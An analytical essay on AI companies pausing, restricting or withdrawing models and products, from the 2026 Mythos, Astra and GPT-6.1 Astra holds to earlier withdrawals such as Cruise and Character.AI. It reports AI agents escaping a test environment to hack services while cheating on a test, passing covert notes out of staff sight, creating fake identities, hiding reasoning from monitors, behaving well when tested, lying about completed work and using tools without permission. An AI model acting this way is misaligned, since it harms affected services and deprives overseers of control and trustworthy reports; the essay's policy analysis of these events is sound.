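Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but said it would not make the model generally available. It feared that criminals or hostile states would use the model to break into computer systems faster than defenders could repair them. The company reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview turned known flaws into working attacks 181 times, while the company's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

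*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic's case was therefore better supported on exploiting flaws, which is the more alarming ability because an attacker needs a working exploit to do any damage.

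Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. The first members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits. Some of Anthropic's competitors therefore had access to a model that was not available to the public.

On 9 June, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Anthropic had kept developing such models in the meantime, and it introduced Claude Mythos 5, a new version of the restricted model, on the same day as Fable 5.

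Sceptics can attribute the restriction to publicity or a chip shortage rather than fear of hackers. Calling a model too dangerous to sell attracts a great deal of attention, and a very large model is expensive to run, so a company short of chips might prefer to have few customers. But a chip shortage would explain a high price or a waiting list better than it explains choosing customers because they maintain important software. The publicity was certainly valuable, but Anthropic gave up two months of sales to most of its customers, so the restriction probably cost it more than delaying an unfinished model would have.

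Restricting a model to trusted users does not stop the model itself from taking unsanctioned actions. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models while testing their hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the actions came from Mythos 5, and the user was a trusted government institute.

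### OpenAI's first pause in training

Forlini (2026) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face and four other services while trying to cheat on a test. The agents had been leaving each other notes for months on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about.

OpenAI immediately stopped all tasks in its research clusters in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more secure form, then checked the remaining jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Forlini called this the first time OpenAI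 had paused any development over safety.

OpenAI first stopped work after the Hugging Face attack, then stopped more under the risk threshold in its written policy. Axios reported that OpenAI staff were already talking about "consciously slowing down research to enhance security" at a conference in the first week of August. The company did not announce until 7 August that Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. That may be true of the permanent rules, but by the company's own account it stopped the first jobs because of the incident.

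The tests on Astra were more specific than anything OpenAI had for GPT-2. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. It might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this version than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as a well-protected browser opened a file.

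On 18 August, OpenAI said that its largest run was still on hold. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described the halt as indefinite and quoted Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, eight days after that article appeared. On 1 September it declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. On 3 September it released the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, to selected organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The model's most advanced hacking abilities remained restricted to a small group of testers.

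OpenAI had evidence that the new safeguards worked. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests still got past Astra's refusals, leaving the company's separate classifiers to catch them. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack by giving the models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat. Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems, while Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of tests.

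The last result is weaker evidence than it seems. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, pointed out that OpenAI's report on the model described it as much harder to monitor than earlier ones. The model could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information, and it was remarkably good at noticing when it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave well in it without being any safer elsewhere. OpenAI sensibly added monitoring that automatically stops suspicious activity, but the monitors rely partly on the visible reasoning that the model can manipulate.

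OpenAI said that the work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the hack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, not counting the pause itself. OpenAI also said it would not charge customers for the new monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It is unclear how much OpenAI lost on its largest run, because in August it called this a planned run that was on hold, but in September it wrote that it had "restarted" the run. OpenAI lost time either way, but if training had already begun, it also had to interrupt expensive work.

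Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing training. Four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. But Anthropic had released Opus 4 on time by the same argument, that a company with adequate safeguards has no reason to stop.

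Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the pause was a good sign. She thinks a pause should give a laboratory "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard, however short or long that is. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take more than a temporary pause by one company. They disagree mainly about the size of the problem. Toner's approach suits a fault such as a leaky test environment, which better isolation and monitoring can fix in a month. It would also work for a harder problem such as alignment, but only if the company were prepared to wait for years.

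Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the effort genuine but gave another motive for it, saying OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers without a pause. If he is right, pausing was partly in the company's commercial interest.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, about three weeks later. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, but on 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model.

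The new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was also more deceptive and more inclined to exceed its instructions, according to Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It would also push ahead with a task without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

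OpenAI's researchers raised these concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision, saying that the company wanted its models to be safe during development as well as after release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This matters because staff can still use a shelved model. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already introduced an alignment test that Astra and similar models had to pass before any internal use, though a model could pass that test and still not be good enough to sell.

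This decision was about release, unlike the Astra pause in August. OpenAI did not present the decision as a reason to stop building such models. It said it would focus on making future models safer, and that it expected them to be even more capable. It halted some training in September for other reasons.

Outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone was debating the matter, because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell cars whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the decision "great news" but wanted independent oversight of such choices.

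Baronchelli's comparison also shows why the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI made a sacrifice. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work and uses their accounts without permission, so OpenAI had a good commercial reason to withhold this model even if nobody there worried about extinction. It had already spent the money on training, and it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue a better version would have brought in. Mythos Preview is harder to explain by commercial interest, because Anthropic withheld an ability that many customers would have paid for.

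GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the cancelled model in mid-November, about seven weeks later. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked the new OpenAI model second to it. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily solve the underlying problem. Better scores from GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests would therefore not prove that OpenAI had found out why the cancelled model deceived people.

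### Anthropic's delayed training run

In November, Anthropic decided to postpone pretraining its next model so that it could first improve its safety and security. Unlike the models in the cases above, this one did not exist yet, so the company could not have tested it for dangerous abilities. The delay was still in force in early December.

Anthropic's hold is also the only one of these that began with pretraining. OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, which works on a model that already has most of its knowledge. Stopping earlier protects better against theft or escape, since an untrained model cannot be stolen or escape. But it does not reduce the risks from existing models, which Anthropic continued to sell and use in its own research.

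Three and a half months earlier, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Its leaders may have changed their minds, or Amodei's September call for slower development may have made it awkward to continue at the same speed. Of all the holds, this one best fits the theory that public warnings lead to pauses, because it followed a warning and no accident came in between. By Lifland's estimate, though, Anthropic gave up only a few days of progress. Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November and said training would otherwise have started that month, so outsiders have no evidence of the original schedule beyond the company's own statement.

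### What triggered the holds, and what stopped

Leaving out Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic did not delay, the cases compare as follows:

| Model | What prompted the hold | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | General fear of misuse | Release of larger versions | Almost nine months | Little sign of misuse, and others had copied it |
| First Claude (2022) | General fear of speeding up AI progress | Release | Up to a year | The best public models had caught up |
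| OpenAI's open-weight model (2025) | Need for more safety tests | Release | 25 days | Test results below the threshold |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Results of hacking tests | General release | About two months | Release of a similar model with safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | A real attack by other models, then hacking tests | Some training, and release | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run; four weeks from announcement to release | New safeguards |
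| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Results of alignment tests | Release | Permanent | A successor after about seven weeks |
| Anthropic's next model (2026) | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Still in force in early December |

In five of the seven cases, the company stopped only the release. In the other two, both in the second half of 2026, the company stopped training for a few weeks. Before the summer of 2026, developers that called a model too dangerous for the public normally kept building the next one.

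The two earliest holds, which were also the longest, came from a general worry at a time when neither company had much to sell. Since then, companies have mostly paused because of a test result or an incident, and have resumed once they could point to a new safeguard or a better score. That is an improvement in one respect, because outsiders can dispute a test result more easily than a general worry. But the holds have become shorter while the measured dangers have grown. This is partly because AI development now moves faster, so a two-month hold in 2026 may be as significant as a year-long one in 2022. The companies also have far more revenue to lose.

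General warnings alone seem able to cause a hold when the company loses little by it. OpenAI had no product in 2019, Anthropic had no customers for Claude in 2022, and the delay in November 2026 probably set progress back by only days. None of the seven cases shows a company giving up a large and certain profit because of a general fear about the future. Anthropic came closest to a large sacrifice with Mythos Preview, but it acted after seeing what the model could do.

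That pattern fits the view that companies act more on their current fears than on their past promises. The weakness of this view is that warnings can also have indirect effects. OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold in 2023, when the abilities it covers were hypothetical, because its staff were already worried about them. Without that earlier worry, OpenAI might have had no test to run on Astra in 2026 and no rule requiring it to slow down.

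When a company held back a model, its competitors rarely did the same, though they did copy its methods for restricting access. By September 2026, OpenAI was releasing its most dangerous model first to selected organisations, much as Anthropic had done in April. Companies can copy a restricted release more easily than a pause because it lets them keep training and sell to their most important customers.

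### Delays that nobody hears about

Announced delays are a poor sample of all delays. Companies often postpone models for ordinary reasons. In 2025, Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family, because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough, according to the Wall Street Journal. If Meta had blamed safety instead, outsiders could not easily have disproved this, so some delays attributed to safety may have been caused by quality problems or a shortage of chips.

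Companies also hold models back quietly. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, well before ChatGPT appeared but did not release it as a public product. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Google executives had explained to staff at an internal meeting that this was partly because wrong answers could damage the company's reputation. If nobody had told a reporter about the meeting, Google would have just looked slow. Google announced a public chatbot two months after the report, under pressure from ChatGPT.

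GPT-6.1 Astra might have stayed secret too. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal reported it, and customers did not know about the model, so they would hardly have missed it. But Jain had given the newspaper an interview, and on the same day the company published its proposal that developers should document the safety of each frontier training run. The news made OpenAI look careful even though it made the model look bad, whether or not the company planned the timing.

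The public list of models delayed, restricted or shelved over safety is probably too short, and it probably contains too many decisions that were good for the company's image. Companies have a reason to publicize holds that make them look responsible or make their technology look powerful, and the hold on Mythos Preview did both. They are more likely to keep quiet about a hold that reveals an embarrassing fault, unless they expect someone to leak it.

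The most important missing number is how often companies have found a serious problem and released the model anyway. GPT-6 Astra is one known example, because OpenAI published its finding that the model was harder to monitor. Without a count, nobody can say whether worrying test results usually or only occasionally lead companies to hold a model back. An outside assessor with access to internal test results could keep that count if it recorded every failed test and what the company did next.

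## AI products withdrawn over harms already seen

Companies have also withdrawn AI products, such as chatbot features and robotaxi services, over harms that had already occurred. These cases make a useful comparison group because warnings of extinction played no part in them. If a few conditions explain why a company withdrew such a product, they may be better predictors of its conduct on frontier models than its leaders' speeches are.

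### Face recognition for the police

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM told members of Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote that IBM opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Critics had complained for years that these systems misidentified people with darker skin.

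An IBM representative said the company had reached its decisions over a period of months, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). IBM must therefore have begun before Floyd's death, although the timing suggests a response to the protests. Reuters' *IBM exits facial recognition business, calls for police reform* (2020) cites a CNBC report that the business brought in no significant revenue, and Verdict, a business site, argued that IBM could not match its rivals' collections of images. Of the cases here, this one has the best evidence of a commercial decision presented as an ethical one. Krishna may still have meant what he wrote, since acting on a principle is easier when the business is already failing.

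IBM did not keep its promise. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reports that in 2023 the company signed a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for the British government. Later stages of the platform include matching faces against a database of photographs for immigration officials and the police. In 2020 IBM had described that kind of matching as the most likely to serve mass surveillance. The company replied that the platform could not take in video, which scanning a crowd would normally require, and that it still did not offer "general purpose" face recognition, a qualifier that left it free to take the contract.

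Two days after IBM acted, Amazon banned the police from using its Rekognition software for a year. Amazon said it hoped this would give Congress enough time to pass rules. It did not explain the timing, according to *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020). The ACLU (2020), a civil liberties group, had been campaigning against the sales for two years. The ACLU's objections had not changed in June 2020, but people were now protesting across the country, so public pressure is the most likely explanation.

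The ban cost Amazon very little. One of its police customers, Washington County in Oregon, had spent about $700 to upload its first large batch of photographs and then paid about $7 a month for all its searches, according to the Daily Herald. At that monthly rate, a thousand customers would have brought in about $84,000 a year. Specialist suppliers such as NEC and IDEMIA also served the police, so departments could switch to them.

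Amazon extended the ban indefinitely in May 2021, and it was still in force when Wilding asked in 2023. Microsoft had promised in June 2020 not to sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law governed it, and it too still prohibited such use. Companies can evidently keep promises that require little sacrifice, at least while that remains true. But in January 2024, according to Computer Weekly, the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition. Whether that broke Amazon's promise depends on whether the FBI counts as a police department and what it used the software for.

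### Faults that companies could quickly undo

Meta put Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, online as a free demo on 15 November 2022. Users soon got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space. Meta took the demo down after three days, which lost it no revenue because the demo was free. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which also made things up.

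Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people in February 2024, after users posted pictures it had made of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google said it had tuned the model to show a diverse range of people but had not accounted for requests where this made no sense. Its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $90 billion in market value in one day soon afterwards. The feature returned in late August, at first only for paying users. Google understood the fault within days but needed six months to correct it, and kept the rest of Gemini available during that time.

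In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged some of their worst ideas. Some of OpenAI's own testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other tests looked good and trial users liked the update. It began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The fault had existed before the launch, but OpenAI acted only once the public could see it. Withdrawing the update was also easy because OpenAI still had the previous version.

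### Injury, abuse and harm to minors

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise kept its service running for three weeks, until California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise also halted driverless operations in other states.

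General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It gave commercial reasons: the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, had carried passengers throughout.

Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots with invented personalities, most of them created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long and intimate conversations with its chatbots. His mother sued that October. The company limited sexual dialogue for minors the same day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, but let minors keep talking to the chatbots for another year.

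In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into seven companies whose chatbots children use. Character.AI responded by citing its safety features and the disclaimers in every chat (Fortune, 2025). About seven weeks later it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. The company said it wanted to set a "precedent that prioritizes teen safety" (Nolan, 2025), and it acknowledged that regulators had been asking questions (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The death and the lawsuit had not led the company to end open-ended chat for minors, so pressure from regulators probably mattered a great deal. The decision was at least partly a legal one, though the company was open about that.

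Minors made up about a tenth of Character.AI's 20 million users. Karandeep Anand, then the company's chief executive, said earlier protections had already driven away much of the under-18 audience, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. The company therefore had less to lose from the ban than it would have had a year earlier. Anand also expected open-ended chat for minors to return once the technology was safer.

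Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform unless it found a suitable buyer. Its finances suggest that it failed because computing cost more than it earned, though an executive elsewhere could take the bankruptcy as proof that restraint kills companies. Computing cost Character.AI $10 million a month in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the technology site 404 Media. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

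If minors brought in revenue in proportion to their numbers, losing all of them would have cost Character.ai about half a million dollars a month even at the peak. The company told the court that legal costs had contributed to its bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In November 2026 a buyer agreed to pay $10 million (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

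Grok's case moved faster. Around the start of 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X used the chatbot to produce tens of thousands of sexualised images of women and girls without their consent, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. xAI first limited image editing to paying subscribers, saying this would stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. Critics accused it of "monetizing abuse", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January and can fine the company up to 10% of its global revenue.

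Two days later xAI blocked all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It promised to block the generation of new images of real people in such clothing only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to a company statement quoted by DW. This limit suggests that conscience was not the company's main motive. The next morning, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation, ThePrint reports.

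Musk has warned about extinction, but his company did not deal quickly with a much smaller and more certain harm. IBM and Amazon, which had no comparable record of such warnings, gave up products.

### Which conditions recur

The table shows each case as it stood just before the company acted. A legal threat counts as strong if a regulator or court was already dealing with the company over the harm. "Business at stake" means the withdrawn product's share of the company's revenue or users. These shares are rough judgements because companies rarely publish revenue for a single feature.

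| Case | Visible harm | Identifiable victim | Legal or regulatory threat | Business at stake | Ease of reversal | Rivals kept selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, face recognition (2020) | Biased errors | No | Weak | Negligible | Moderate | Yes |
| Amazon, police use of Rekognition (2020) | Biased errors, though disputed | No | Weak | Negligible | Easy | Yes |
| Meta, Galactica demo (2022) | False scientific text | No | None | None | Easy | Yes |
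| Cruise, robotaxis (2023) | Serious injury | Yes | Strong | Nearly all of Cruise | Hard | Yes |
| Google, Gemini images of people (2024) | Offensive and false images | No | Weak | Small | Moderate | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update (2025) | Flattery and bad advice | No | Weak | Almost none | Easy | Yes |
| Character.AI, open-ended chat for minors (2025) | Deaths and self-harm | Yes | Strong | About 10% of users | Moderate | Yes |
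| xAI, Grok image editing (2026) | Sexual abuse | Yes | Strong | Small | Easy | Yes |

None of the companies voluntarily gave up most of its business. In seven of the eight cases, the company put no more than about a tenth of its business at risk. The exception was Cruise, which a regulator forced to withdraw its product in its most important market.

The same three cases involved both a named victim and a strong legal threat. Those companies did not act especially quickly, although their products had done the worst harm. Meta and OpenAI acted within three days on faults that had hurt nobody as badly as Cruise's robotaxi or Character.AI's chatbots did. Companies seem to stop quickly when withdrawing a product costs little and is easy to reverse, while legal pressure explains why they stop when they would rather not.

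Rivals kept selling similar products in all eight cases. Companies evidently can stop alone when they have little to lose, which weakens any general claim that competition makes restraint impossible. These cases do not refute the narrower claim that a company would lose too much by stopping alone when its main product is at stake.

These patterns rest on a skewed sample because it includes only withdrawals, all of which followed a visible harm. A fair test also needs products that did similar harm and stayed available, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI was also among the seven companies in the FTC's inquiry and faced a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to a teenager's suicide. It added protections but did not bar teenagers from open-ended conversation. A teenager's death, a lawsuit and a federal inquiry therefore do not always lead a company to withdraw a product. Conversation is ChatGPT's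 central function, and teenagers use it for schoolwork as well as companionship, so a ban like Character.AI's would have removed much more of the product's purpose.

### How far the comparison reaches

Most of the conditions in the table are absent when a catastrophe is only feared. Nobody has died, no regulator is pursuing the company over it, and the product at risk may be nearly everything the company sells. This evidence alone suggests that companies would keep developing AI until something terrible happened. But the comparison has three weaknesses, which do not all bias it in the same direction.

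Most of these products were small, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do with its main source of revenue. Cruise is the closest case, and it is discouraging because the company kept operating for three weeks after the injury. But a short pause in training would leave existing models on sale, so it may be more like Google's decision on Gemini images than like the end of Cruise.

The harms had also already happened, so companies did not need to estimate a probability, and critics could point to evidence such as a picture or a court filing. However, a worrying test result, as with Mythos Preview, or a smaller accident, such as the Hugging Face attack, can sometimes prompt companies to act before more serious harm occurs. Companies may therefore respond before a catastrophe if there are early signs of it.

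The companies also usually had a fix available. OpenAI could restore an older version of GPT-4o, and xAI could block certain requests. No one has a comparable fix for the risk that people lose control of a much more capable system, so a company that paused for that reason could not tell its investors when it would resume. The lack of a fix makes a long pause less likely than these withdrawals suggest, but also more important.

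The size of a possible catastrophe may not outweigh all this, even though executives and their families would be among the dead. Neither the GPT-4o testers' doubts nor the ACLU's two-year campaign stopped a product until the pressure became public. A warning about extinction starts with the same disadvantage, and heeding it would require the company to give up more.

California could stop Cruise's main business over a single injury, without persuading its executives or waiting for its rivals, because the state requires a permit to run driverless cars. Developers don't need a similar permit to train a frontier model.

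## What companies did after calling for a slowdown

No regulator licenses the training of frontier models, so a general slowdown has so far depended on the companies themselves. Their leaders and staff have called for one several times. Each call can serve as a rough before-and-after test. If it had an effect, the companies behind it should afterwards have trained, released or bought less than they otherwise would have.

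### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They included the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elon Musk is the only AI company leader whom *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* names as a signatory.

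No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, so the company may have met the letter's terms without changing its plans. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and later reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. Musk registered xAI in the month he signed the letter and spent the proposed pause building it as a competitor. He introduced the company in July and released its chatbot, Grok, in November. Its first model was weaker than GPT-4, so xAI stayed within the letter's terms.

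The letter did not bring about a slowdown, but it is a poor test of whether companies act on their own warnings, because hardly anyone who ran an AI company had signed it.

Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He argued that the models of that period could not act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so using them to study how AI might go wrong was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but work on inspections for AI could have started in 2023 without better models. Anthropic itself wrote in June 2026 that countries had needed decades to build the inspections and trust behind arms control treaties, and that AI developers did not have that long.

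### The appeals of 2026

The 2026 appeals came from inside the companies. On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of its Anthropic Institute. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies released a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no laboratory could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared six days later.

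| Appeal | What it asks for | From whom | Trigger | Check | What the author's company promises to do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | A six-month stop to training beyond GPT-4 | All laboratories, or else governments | None, it was to start at once | "Verifiable", but by no named body | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | The option to slow or pause | Leading developers in several countries | Left open | Developers can confirm that others have stopped | Nothing |
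| Staff letter, July 2026 | Tools for pacing automated AI research | The US government | None, it asks for no slowdown yet | Part of what the tools would provide | Nothing |
| Pachocki, 6 September 2026 | Voluntary slowdowns, then compulsory safety standards | All laboratories and governments | Too little confidence in safety, with no set test | Auditors, government agencies or international bodies | To withhold further scaling "as needed" |
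| Amodei, 12 September 2026 | Slower improvement in AI capabilities | Frontier companies, then democratic and authoritarian governments | None, it should start now | Outside evaluators working inside each company | To admit the evaluators |

Only the 2023 letter asked anyone to stop training immediately. In June 2026, Favaro and Clark wrote that it would be good "to have the option" of slowing or temporarily pausing. Scientific American accurately reported their view that companies should be ready to slow down, but the title of Fudan University's article overstated it by describing Anthropic as "calling for a pause". In August, Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) made the opposite mistake. It described a slowdown, although OpenAI had completely stopped reinforcement learning for some of its models for two weeks.

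In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if there were a system for verifying that other developers had done the same, and if the others near the frontier then did so. Neither condition was met. Favaro and Clark added that a credible pause would need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but they did not propose any. They rejected pausing alone because it would change which company was in front without giving society the wider discussion it needs.

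The essay's evidence for urgency came from Anthropic's own work. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. In a recurring test of how much Claude can speed up the training of a small model, its average result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Five days after publishing these figures, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The release was consistent with the essay, as anything else the company did that summer would have been, because the essay required nothing of Anthropic until others acted.

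The July letter's signatories asked for even less. They requested that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the policy expert Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

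The letter matters more for who signed it than for what it asks. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, includes 1,134 people, of whom 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. According to figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, about 10% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Senior people were more likely to sign, and xAI was conspicuously absent. Almost a quarter of the first-day signatories withheld their names, so some of them probably expected even this mild request to cause them trouble.

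OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that AI progress might become so fast "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, accused the signatories of downplaying the danger, because readers could take "emerging risks" to mean the security problems of 2026 when many signatories had human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought it had to be, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer important signatories.

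### Two essays in September

Pachocki went further than his colleagues had in July. He wanted voluntary slowdowns to become common before any shared rules existed, and he wanted the companies' safety frameworks to become compulsory standards for continuing development. His main reason was that OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which he said was becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, are getting better at manipulating it, and can do more without writing anything down.

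His promise that OpenAI would withhold scaling "as needed" is the only one in the table that covers development itself. But he did not say what evidence would make this necessary or who would decide, so a company could follow his essay while either speeding up or slowing down. He also argued that building defences against other people's AI was the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly, and wrote that OpenAI was focusing its research on recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

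OpenAI's other announcements suggested it was speeding up. On the day the essay appeared, the company reported that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every working day of its human researchers (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). It had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, while the company's largest training run was still on hold. By that measure at least, OpenAI was doing more research than before despite the hold.

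Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a large group of badly aligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

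His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR continuing access, similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

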